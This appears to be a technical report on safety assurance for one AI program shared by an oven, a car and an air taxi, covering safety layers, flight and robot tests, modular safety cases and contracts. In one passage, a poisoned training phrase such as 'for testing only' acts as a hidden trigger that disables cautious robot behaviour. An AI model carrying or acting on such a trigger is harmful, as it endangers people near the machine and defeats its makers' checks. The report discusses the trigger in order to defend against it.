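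Interlocks can still fail. The contacts of an oven's cut-out may weld together, and nobody will notice until the oven overheats. A manufacturer can add a second cut-out or have the oven test the first one regularly. Even a working cut-out protects only against overheating. Some plastics melt below 180 degrees, an ordinary baking temperature, so a cut-out set to 300 degrees would not stop the oven from melting a plastic tray.

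The safety layer needs much more information to enforce a car's braking envelope. It can measure the car's speed from the wheels, but it needs radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) or cameras to measure the clear distance ahead. It also has to estimate how slippery the road is before it brakes. The backup must keep steering during the stop, and it needs its own power supply in case the fault that stopped the program also cut off the main one.

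For the air taxi, *flight-envelope protection* keeps the tilt, speed and height within limits that the aircraft can handle. This prevents a loss of control, but the layer must also keep a landing pad within reach. Suppose the battery will last ten minutes and landing takes three. At 200 km/h in still air, the aircraft can fly another 23 km before it has to start landing, but only 17.5 km into a 50 km/h headwind. The layer has to divert the aircraft while a free pad is still within that range.

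The last few metres are the hardest, because someone may be standing on the pad. The company could put fences and sensors around each pad so that the aircraft would not need a neural network to check whether the pad was clear. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something similar for an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated AI perception if it ran on an isolated track. But this restricts the air taxi to prepared pads, and an emergency may force it to land elsewhere.

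By this point, the company has built an autopilot that can navigate, choose a pad and land, and has developed it to level A for one type of aircraft. The shared program may still choose better routes, fly more smoothly or recognise hazards earlier, but it no longer saves the company the cost of writing flight software, which was one of the main reasons for sharing it. The oven's safety layer costs very little, so this approach makes more economic sense for machines like the oven, even though the shared program is least useful there.

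### Results from a fighter jet and robot arms

The best flight evidence comes from the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe five flights in September 2024 with a safety layer based on control barrier functions. The layer repeatedly calculated whether the jet could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking any of its limits. As the margin shrank, the layer blended the pilot's commands with those for the turn, using

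command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

where λ rises from nearly 0, far from the limits, to 1 at the edge of the safe region.

The pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, they flew towards a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the jet stayed between them. In others, they flew towards the boundary of a closed airspace, sometimes while descending towards the floor. The layer passed all 14 tests. That is impressive for a fast aircraft, but even if the tests were independent, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The layer was supervising a human pilot, so the flights do not show how it would handle a neural network's mistakes.

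As the jet approached the floor, the layer sometimes began to take control too early, while the jet was still relatively far from the limit. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The forces on the jet also briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, because the layer's model was simpler than the aircraft's actual response. Singletary and colleagues could reduce the bouncing by giving the layer more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit.

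Huang and colleagues tested a safety layer with AI programs in control. They put an obstacle in the way of a robot arm that had to place a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. Two general robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, did each task 20 times under each condition:

| Training demonstrations | Safety layer | Runs without a collision | Runs completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% |
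| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5–40% |
| Varied | Yes | 100% | 65–90% |

The layer prevented every collision, but at first it also kept the arm from doing most of its work. When it pushed the arm off its usual path, the arm ended up in positions that the model's training had not covered, and the model could not continue. Huang and colleagues improved this by training the models on demonstrations that reached the goal in several ways. The varied training was not enough without the layer. With the layer off, π0.5 avoided the obstacle in the sponge task in only 65–80% of runs, and in 35–50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

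Each machine's safety layer puts the shared program in different situations. A car's layer may leave the car stopped at an odd angle, while an air taxi's layer may hand back control halfway through a turn. The manufacturer has to train and test the program for both, so adding a layer to one machine can create new work on the program they all share.

Engineers also want layers that intervene gently. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that, in a simulated driving task, a smoother layer changed the program's commands by 45% less than one that switched completely to a backup, and kept the car equally safe. How often a layer intervenes also matters. If a car's layer checks for danger 20 times a second and wrongly brakes once in a million checks, the car will brake for no reason about once every 14 hours of driving. Across 10 million cars, each driven for an hour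 a day, that is about 720,000 false alarms a day, and some would cause rear-end collisions.

In a few cases, engineers can correct every wrong answer. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied simplified systems that tell an aircraft how to avoid another one. A large table already lists the right advice for every combination of distances, angles and other values on a grid. They trained a network to reproduce at least 97% of the table, then stored the remaining answers in a small table that overrides the network. For the version that advises on turns, the network and small table together used almost a thousand times less memory than the original table and gave the right answer at every point on the grid.

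This method needs a complete list of inputs and their right answers, which does not exist for camera pictures. There are more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of even 100 by 100 pixels. The method could make a good collision-avoidance layer for an air taxi, but it could not correct a network that detects people on a landing pad.

### When the layer makes the same mistake

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between guards that use no AI and guards that depend on it, usually to perceive their surroundings. They argue that engineers can give strong assurance only for the first kind. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can determine its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the drone remains safe even if the AI makes mistakes inside the block.

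The safety layer on Huang and colleagues' robot arm depends on AI, because it uses a neural network to find the obstacle in the camera image before it calculates the distance. The mathematical guarantee that the arm will avoid the obstacle holds only if the network detects the obstacle and locates it correctly. Any car whose checker uses the doer's list of nearby objects has the same weakness. If a pedestrian is missing from that list, the checker will calculate that the road is clear, even if it makes no error in the calculation.

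A safety layer prevents much less harm if it shares the program's perception errors, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the program gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the layer misses one in 1,000 of these. Harm then occurs about once in 10 million hours. But if half of the dangerous commands come from perception errors that also affect the layer, it stops none of those, and harm occurs about once in 20,000 hours. Even if the layer caught all the other dangerous commands, this figure would barely change.

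The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows that perception can fail even when the sensors work. A self-driving Uber car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how the software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. It never established a path for her. A checker that relied on this software would have had the same problem.

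A simpler layer might have done better by treating anything solid as an obstacle. The formula above gives a stopping distance of about 48 metres at 70 km/h, roughly the car's speed, and the car was still about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before the collision. But the layer would also have had to predict that she would move into the car's lane, because a car that braked for every solid object beside the road would be almost unusable.

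Simple braking layers also leave many accidents uncovered. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of crashes into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

Even with perfect perception, the safety layer will sometimes act too late to prevent a collision. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers about seven metres before its brakes act. At the braking rate used above, it is still going at 46 km/h when it reaches the child. The layer could prevent this by limiting the car's speed as if a child were hidden behind every parked vehicle, but the limit would then be 28 km/h on many ordinary streets. The manufacturer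 has to choose between a layer that sometimes acts too late and one that often slows the car unnecessarily.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several layers. Nuclear power stations have a normal control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system built to the highest standard. The limitation system makes shutdowns rare, but the safety argument does not depend on it. For a car, they propose a main AI program, a different AI program that handles only safety, and a conventional emergency brake.

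They give the example of a cardboard box on the road. The main program might recognise the box and prepare to drive over it, but the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car abruptly. The safety program could avoid this by changing lanes earlier. They also suggest using different conventional guards in different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic, and cameras without AI that control the car's speed on motorways. Another component would detect the conditions and select the guard, so engineers would have to develop that component to a high standard too.

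This is a convincing way to use an AI guard without relying on it for the final safety claim. But the conventional guard at the end still has to prevent every serious hazard that the others miss, and nobody has yet shown that a guard without AI can do this for a car in a city.

### Does a general robot need a general guard?

The difficulty is greatest for semantic hazards. A control barrier function can keep a knife away from a hand, but it cannot keep a blueberry from a one-year-old unless something first recognises the blueberry, estimates the child's age and connects the two with choking. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest that guardrails for general robots may have to be "safety generalists", with an understanding of safety as broad as the robots' tasks require.

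A safety layer is appealing largely because it is supposed to be simple enough to verify. If preventing some household hazards requires a layer that can interpret situations involving kitchens, medicines and small children, that layer would be about as hard to verify as the program it supervises. It might even start from the same base model and fail in the same situations.

Researchers have begun to build such guards. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work that uses control barrier functions to enforce semantic constraints on robots. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained one guard to follow written rules such as "avoid the milk box" and compared it with separate guards for each object. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to move a block without touching forbidden objects. Without a guard, it hit one in 76% of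 runs. When the guards worked from camera images, the separate ones reduced this to 56% and the general one to 46%. However, the arm finished the task in every run without a guard, but in only 40% of runs with the general guard.

In a second task, wiping a table, the separate guards did better, with collisions in 58% of runs compared with 72% for the general guard. Across the two tasks, being general did not clearly make the guard worse, but neither kind was nearly good enough to protect people. In another test of the block task, the general guard's collision rate rose from 26% with objects from its training to 52% with new ones.

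Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models whether pictures showed that a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 4.8% of the safe pictures. Several others recognised almost none. Newer models may well do better, but a guard as accurate as the best one would miss nearly half of the violations. It could still reduce the number of accidents as an intermediate layer, provided the manufacturer does not rely on it to prevent them all.

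The conventional safety layer is still worth having against physical dangers, even in a general robot. Limits on the robot's speed and force reduce the harm from many mistakes that no guard recognises, such as misjudging where a person's arm is, but they don't help in the blueberry example.

The robot could also ask a person when it is unsure, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests would overwhelm the people answering them. Better sensors would help with some hazards. For example, Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot that cannot smell may serve spoiled milk, and that a guard relying on the same cameras would not stop it.

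## What would a safety case for one program in many machines contain?

A manufacturer that has tested the shared program and built a safety layer into each machine still has to explain why this makes the machines acceptably safe. Showing that the program is safe does not show that every machine using it is safe, so the manufacturer cannot rely on that argument to cover the oven, the car and the air taxi with one safety case.

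The argument fails because safety depends on the surrounding system. In Leveson's example, nobody can call a valve safe without describing the plant around it. *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, by Graydon and Bate, gives a software example, in which a program estimates how much fuel a lorry has left. A wrong estimate is dangerous only because the lorry can then run out of fuel, and some heavy vehicles are hard to control without engine power.

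The failure rate that He and colleagues define leads to the same conclusion, because how often each situation occurs depends on the whole machine and its surroundings. Engineers cannot calculate the rate until they specify both. The acceptable rate also differs between machines. He and colleagues cite a limit of one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects, which is far looser than the limit for aircraft.

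The program can't meet one set of requirements for every machine. The oven requires it to cut the power when the camera can't see, but doing that in the air taxi would bring the aircraft down. Even the more modest claim that the program meets its requirements therefore depends on the machine, so the safety case has to separate what is true of the program in every machine from what is true only in a particular one.

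### How engineers write down the argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after fatal accidents of their own. Regulators set goals, and each company had to argue that it met them.

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A *goal* is a claim, and a *strategy* is a way of breaking it down into smaller goals. A *solution* is a reference to evidence, such as a test report. Engineers also record the *context* in which a goal applies and any *assumption* that they accept without proof. Part of the oven's argument might look like this:

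- Goal 1: The oven causes a dangerous failure less than once in 10 million hours of use.
  - Context: an ordinary home kitchen.
  - Assumption: nobody covers the air vents.
  - Strategy: deal with each hazard on the hazard list.
    - Goal 2: The heat goes off before the oven overheats. Solution: tests of the thermal cut-out.
    - Goal 3: The program rarely heats a plastic dish. Solution: trials with plastic and ceramic dishes.
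    - Goal 4: The hazard list is complete. Solution: an independent review and reports of past oven fires.

Goal 4 is easy to forget, but without it, goals 2 and 3 could be true and the oven could start a fire in a way that nobody had listed. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend making each step deductive wherever possible, so that the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Where engineers can't do this, they should mark the gap and examine it. The word "rarely" in goal 3 leaves such a gap, because nobody can calculate the rate in goal 1 from it.

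### A common part, three machine parts and contracts

A large safety case can consist of modules, each with its own argument. Kelly (2001) developed this approach in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* for aircraft whose functions share computers. The usual safety case described one fixed system, but airlines and air forces wanted to rearrange the functions later.

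British aerospace companies tried a modular safety case on a real aircraft's mission computer. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) describes how they wrote a modular case for the software alone, alongside the conventional one, so the aircraft project did not depend on the experiment. The modules about parts of the system contained guarantees about how each part behaved, but often no claim about safety. A safety argument emerged only when the engineers linked the modules.

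The top claim in the common part of the safety case should be that a particular file of weights, running on listed chips with listed cameras, behaves as the supplier has promised. Each manufacturer would then use those promises in its own argument that its machine is safe.

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Owner | Can other machines use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Each machine runs the weights that the supplier tested | Checksums and signed releases | Supplier | Yes, after checking the installed file |
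| Common | The training data contain no known hidden triggers | Data records and simulated attacks | Supplier | Yes, but it is weak everywhere |
| Common | The program reports a blocked camera promptly | Contract tests | Supplier and each manufacturer | The method, but few of the results |
| Oven | The heat goes off before the oven overheats | Cut-out tests | Oven maker | Only ovens with the same cut-out and similar heating |
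| Oven | The program rarely heats a plastic dish | Trials with dishes | Oven maker | Only very similar ovens |
| Car | The car can stop within the clear distance ahead | Brake and radar tests | Carmaker | Only cars with similar brakes and sensors |
| Car | The program drives well on the intended roads | Simulation, track and road tests | Carmaker | Recordings may help train the program for other machines |
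| Air taxi | The aircraft stays under control if the program fails | Level A flight software and flight tests | Air taxi company | Only the same type of aircraft |
| Air taxi | The aircraft lands only on a clear pad | Pad sensors, simulation and flight tests | Air taxi company | Only aircraft that use similar pads |

Hidden triggers belong in the common part of the safety case because every machine could inherit them. Sinha and colleagues describe how someone could poison a base model's training data so that a phrase such as "for testing only" switches off cautious behaviour in any robot built on it. Robot makers often can't see all of that data, so a search that finds no trigger is weak evidence that none exists. Finding a trigger in one machine is a strong reason to check the rest.

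Ruiz López proposes four tests for reusing a component: whether it performs the function the new system needs, whether it meets the new system's standard, whether its developers worked to a high enough integrity level, and whether reuse makes business sense. The dish trials fail the first test for an air taxi, so the company need not apply the other three, but evidence about a shared chip might pass all four.

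She also recommends a separate project for joining the components, with its own list of work. The supplier has to complete some tasks before delivering the program, such as documenting its processing time, and the manufacturer has to complete others afterwards, such as measuring that time in the finished machine. Without such a list, each company can easily assume that the other did the test.

### One contract in detail

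In a *contract*, the supplier guarantees some behaviour provided certain assumptions hold. Graydon and Bate list examples from earlier research, such as a component that never uses more than 100 bytes of memory or a service that always finishes within 150 milliseconds. "The program sees well" would be useless as a guarantee because no test could disprove it.

A blocked camera is a good subject for a contract because it matters in all three machines. The supplier might guarantee the following for one release of the weights, with one model of chip and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second:

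- If steam, dirt, fog or glare hides at least half of the picture, the program sends a "view blocked" signal within 0.2 seconds. It fails to do so in fewer than one in 1,000 blockages.
- While the view is clear, the program sends a false signal less than once in 100 hours.

In return, each manufacturer has to fit the listed camera and chip, keep the lens below 70 degrees, and reserve enough computing time for the program. It also has to make the machine respond to the signal. The oven has to turn off the heat within five seconds. The car has to start slowing down within 0.1 seconds, using its radar and its own steering backup. The air taxi's flight software has to stop using the program's picture of the scene at once and fly on other sensors.

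Under the 3/*n* rule, engineers need 3,000 independent blockages without a miss to support the first guarantee with 95% confidence, and 300 hours of clear view without a false signal to support the second. They have to repeat the tests for each machine, because tests with steam on an oven camera provide little evidence about low sun on a windscreen. The supplier can still write one test procedure, and one piece of software to count the misses, for all the machines.

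Each manufacturer can also use the contract to work out how much protection it has to add. Suppose something blocks the air taxi's camera once in 100 flight hours. If the program misses one blockage in 1,000, an unreported blockage occurs once in 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition, so the company has to show that its other sensors and flight software prevent a crash in all but one of every 10,000 such cases. An oven with a reliable thermal cut-out depends much less on the program for safety.

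One contract can also depend on another. The supplier can promise a signal within 0.2 seconds only if the chip maker guarantees the processing speed, which may depend on the cooling. Fenn and colleagues note that a guarantee holds only when all its assumptions are met, so one missing guarantee can undermine the safety cases of several machines.

The supplier writes these contracts before it knows every customer's hazards, as with the car industry's safety elements out of context. Graydon and Bate therefore call them "guesses about what might be required". They want the manufacturer's own analysts to search the new setting for anything that undermines the evidence, even if the listed assumptions hold, because nobody can list every assumption that software relies on.

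### What existing methods add

Engineers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to argue that a learned component is safe. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In one of their examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. They turn this into a requirement that the box the network draws around each pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person.

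AMLAS starts from the machine's safety requirements, so engineers would have to go through it separately for the oven, the car and the air taxi, even if all three used identical weights. They could reuse some data and tools. Hawkins and colleagues also concentrate on networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, so the method is less suited to a program built on a large model trained on internet data.

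Habli and colleagues give an example of this work. A program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, recommended large, sudden changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. Engineers added a penalty for such changes and gave the program information about the previous dose. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%, still more than twice the doctors' rate. The work exposed a hazard that a general accuracy score could have hidden.

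AMLAS requires a lot of paperwork even for a narrow component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, and notes that AMLAS produces 34 items of safety evidence. A supplier of a general program would need similar evidence for many more functions.

York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole machine. Engineers have to argue that the machine stays safe both in its intended conditions and outside them. For example, an air taxi approved for clear weather may meet unexpected fog and still has to land. Engineers examine how the machine's decisions could lead to harm, then set requirements and operating limits to prevent that harm.

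For the car, engineers can also use UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case should address, but it sets no pass mark for driving. The lists are useful reminders for a road vehicle, but most of them have little to do with cooking or flight. The standard also requires companies to choose measurements that would show when a claim in the case is no longer true, such as how often a carmaker's cars brake late for pedestrians.

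The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument connects such pieces. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk, which matters for people who live under an air taxi's route but never fly in one. The level below contains a separate safety argument for each system, supported by arguments about the AI models inside it. Habli and colleagues say that a ground-based system and an airborne one might each need a separate argument within a larger aviation case, which is close to the arrangement proposed here.

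In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan make an argument for general-purpose models that mainly concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. It draws on recent work on the most capable AI models, whose developers, they note, increasingly include safety cases in their safety policies. For a program that controls ovens and aircraft, failing to see a person is the more immediate problem. The part of the safety case shared by all the machines would therefore need contracts about perception and timing as well as evidence about misuse.

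Companies have published some outlines of real safety cases. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, released its framework in 2021, and Waymo described its approach for robotaxis in 2023, but neither document contained all the evidence. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires manufacturers of driverless cars to submit a safety case to an authority, but they may have commercial reasons to keep it private. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of actual AI systems, because without them each company has to learn from its own mistakes.

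### Which parts does a change reopen?

Fenn and colleagues found that after many changes to an aircraft system, recertifying it cost nearly as much as the first certification, or more. They wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change. If engineers change one module and its guarantees still hold, they don't need to revise the arguments that rely on those guarantees.

| Change | What engineers must examine again | What normally remains valid |
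|---|---|---|
| New weights | Every contract about the program's behaviour, and each machine's tests of the program | The cut-out, the flight software and evidence about the chip |
| A different camera in the car | Contracts that name the camera, and the car's perception tests | The oven and air taxi parts |
| A slower chip in the oven | Timing contracts and the oven's tests | The car and air taxi parts |
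| Night flights | The air taxi's hazard list, operating conditions and perception tests | The oven and car parts |

New weights reopen more of the safety case than any other change, because even a little retraining can alter the program's behaviour in any situation. The supplier could still automate much of the work by running every contract test overnight. If the new release passes, each manufacturer has to repeat only its own tests. A company that wants to reuse old test results has to explain why the change could not have affected those results, which is very hard to do for a neural network.

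An accident should also reopen parts of the case. In commercial aviation, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, companies report all incidents promptly, investigators examine them dispassionately, and the FAA can order corrections or ground a fleet. The supplier of a shared program would need a similar system across industries. It would keep a register of the guarantees each machine relies on and, when an incident casts doubt on a guarantee, tell every affected manufacturer within a day or so.

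Suppose a car drives into low sun, and the program fails to send the "view blocked" signal. One miss doesn't disprove a guarantee that allows one in 1,000, but it may be a sign that low sun causes far more misses than other blockages. The air taxi company might suspend landings towards the sun until engineers have tested the program in low sun. The oven maker could close its review within an hour, because its camera sits behind a door under a lamp. If the car had crashed because of worn brakes, only the car's part of the safety case would need a review.

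The system should also cover near misses. An oven maker may not think to report that steam blinded the program for two seconds and the cut-out prevented overheating, but the air taxi company would want to know. The companies would have to agree in advance to share these reports. Ruiz López notes a conflict between keeping a component's details confidential and giving others access to its evidence. A supplier may also be reluctant to send one customer's failures to another.

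### What a compressed copy inherits

Some machines will run a compressed copy of the program, which engineers have to test again. Graydon and Bate would have them repeat a component's unit tests even if the only change were compiling the same code for a new microcontroller.

The copy can inherit the data records, the test pictures and the machine's hazard list. It can also inherit part of the original's measured performance if engineers compare the two directly. The copy can be wrong about a picture only if the original is also wrong or if the two give different answers, so

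error rate of the copy ≤ error rate of the original + rate of disagreement

Suppose the original made no errors on 3,000 labelled pictures from the oven. Engineers can then be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. They next run both networks on 300,000 unlabelled pictures from the same kind of oven and find no disagreements, so they can be 95% confident that the networks disagree on fewer than one in 100,000 pictures. Adding the two bounds puts the copy's error rate below 1.01 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

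This takes little work because nobody has to label the 300,000 pictures. But if the networks disagree on 1,500 of them, the bound rises to about 0.6%, and testing the copy itself will probably give a better result. The method also works best for definite answers, such as "plastic" or "ceramic". Small differences in steering commands at each moment can add up and take a car into a different lane, so a copy for the car would need driving tests as well.

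### Are the common guarantees too weak?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a general-purpose AI system should perhaps have stronger assurance than a specialised one because more applications depend on it. They add that strong assurance is harder to achieve because nobody knows all the general-purpose system's uses. They loosely associate weak assurance with a failure rate of one in 1,000, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion. On this scale, the blocked-camera contract offers weak assurance. Modest assurance would take about three million blockages without a miss.

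For an air taxi, this objection is largely correct. The common part can't support a level A claim, and most of the safety case has to rest on conventional flight software. The objection is weaker for an oven, because a weak guarantee about dishes is acceptable when a cut-out prevents the worst outcome. A car is in between, and how strong the program's guarantee must be depends on which accidents the car's safety layer can prevent.

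The contracts at least make the weakness visible. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. A company that writes the second kind must state the constraints, so an assessor can check whether the machine satisfies them.

### Do safety cases encourage people to see what they want to see?

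People who write a safety case usually want to show that the machine is safe, so they may look harder for favourable evidence than for problems. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. The official review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A supplier with billions of trouble-free oven hours could easily make the same mistake. It would also be under more pressure than most to accept the common part, since rejecting it would delay three products.

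Bloomfield and Rushby try to counter this bias in *Assurance 2.0* by having engineers search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. A team can also write a *countercase*, a full argument that the machine is unsafe. They recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and mention a measure of its weight:

(*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) ÷ (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false))

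A result near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, and zero means it gives no support. Suppose the claim is that the program lands an air taxi safely. The program's clean record in ovens is about equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the result is about zero, however many hours the record covers.

The weight of 10,000 flight hours without a crash depends on the crash rate we want to rule out. A program that crashed once in 1,000 hours on average would almost certainly have crashed by then, so the flights are strong evidence against that rate, with a weight close to 1. A program that crashed once in 20,000 hours would have a 61% chance of the same clean record, which reduces the weight to about 0.24. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to exact numbers, but even a rough judgement would show the problem with the oven hours.

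These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence about how well they work. Habli and colleagues report criticism that even ordinary safety cases lack robust evidence that they are effective. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence. The paper still applies the method to advanced AI, partly because it could allow useful comparisons of confidence even if it can't give an absolute probability. Such comparisons could help a manufacturer choose between two releases of the weights, but they would not show that either release meets aviation's limit.

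### Would separate models be easier to justify?

A narrow model is usually easier to justify. Engineers can list the hazards of a network that only distinguishes plastic from ceramic and choose its training data with those hazards in mind. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a company loses this control over the data when it builds on a general model that someone else has trained. Updating a separate oven model also leaves the air taxi's safety case unchanged.

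The cost comparison is less one-sided, because separate models need separate training. The following figures are invented and cover five years. In this example, even the separate models share tools and test methods.

| Cost in millions of dollars | One program in all three machines | Shared by car and air taxi, separate for oven | Three separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and training | 400 | 410 | 500 |
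| Shared tools, records and contracts | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| The machines' own safety cases | 405 | 405 | 375 |
| Testing updates | 220 | 205 | 205 |
| Larger chips for 10 million ovens | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,385 | 1,080 | 1,110 |

The result is clearest for the oven. It needs only a small model, which costs $10 million to train in this comparison, while putting the shared program in every oven adds $30 to each one. Even if the chip cost a tenth as much, a separate oven model would still be slightly cheaper.

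The decision is closer for the car and the air taxi. Sharing a program saves $90 million in training but adds $60 million in assurance, half of it to show that what the program learned elsewhere does no harm in flight. If that work cost $60 million instead of $30 million, the net saving would disappear. The figures assume that the cars receive 20 updates and the air taxis only five, because each update costs much more to approve for flight.

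The $30 million difference is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, so safety should matter more than cost in this choice. Training on road data could justify the extra assurance work if it greatly reduced the program's mistakes in rare flight situations. A trial against a flight-only model could show whether it does before the company commits.
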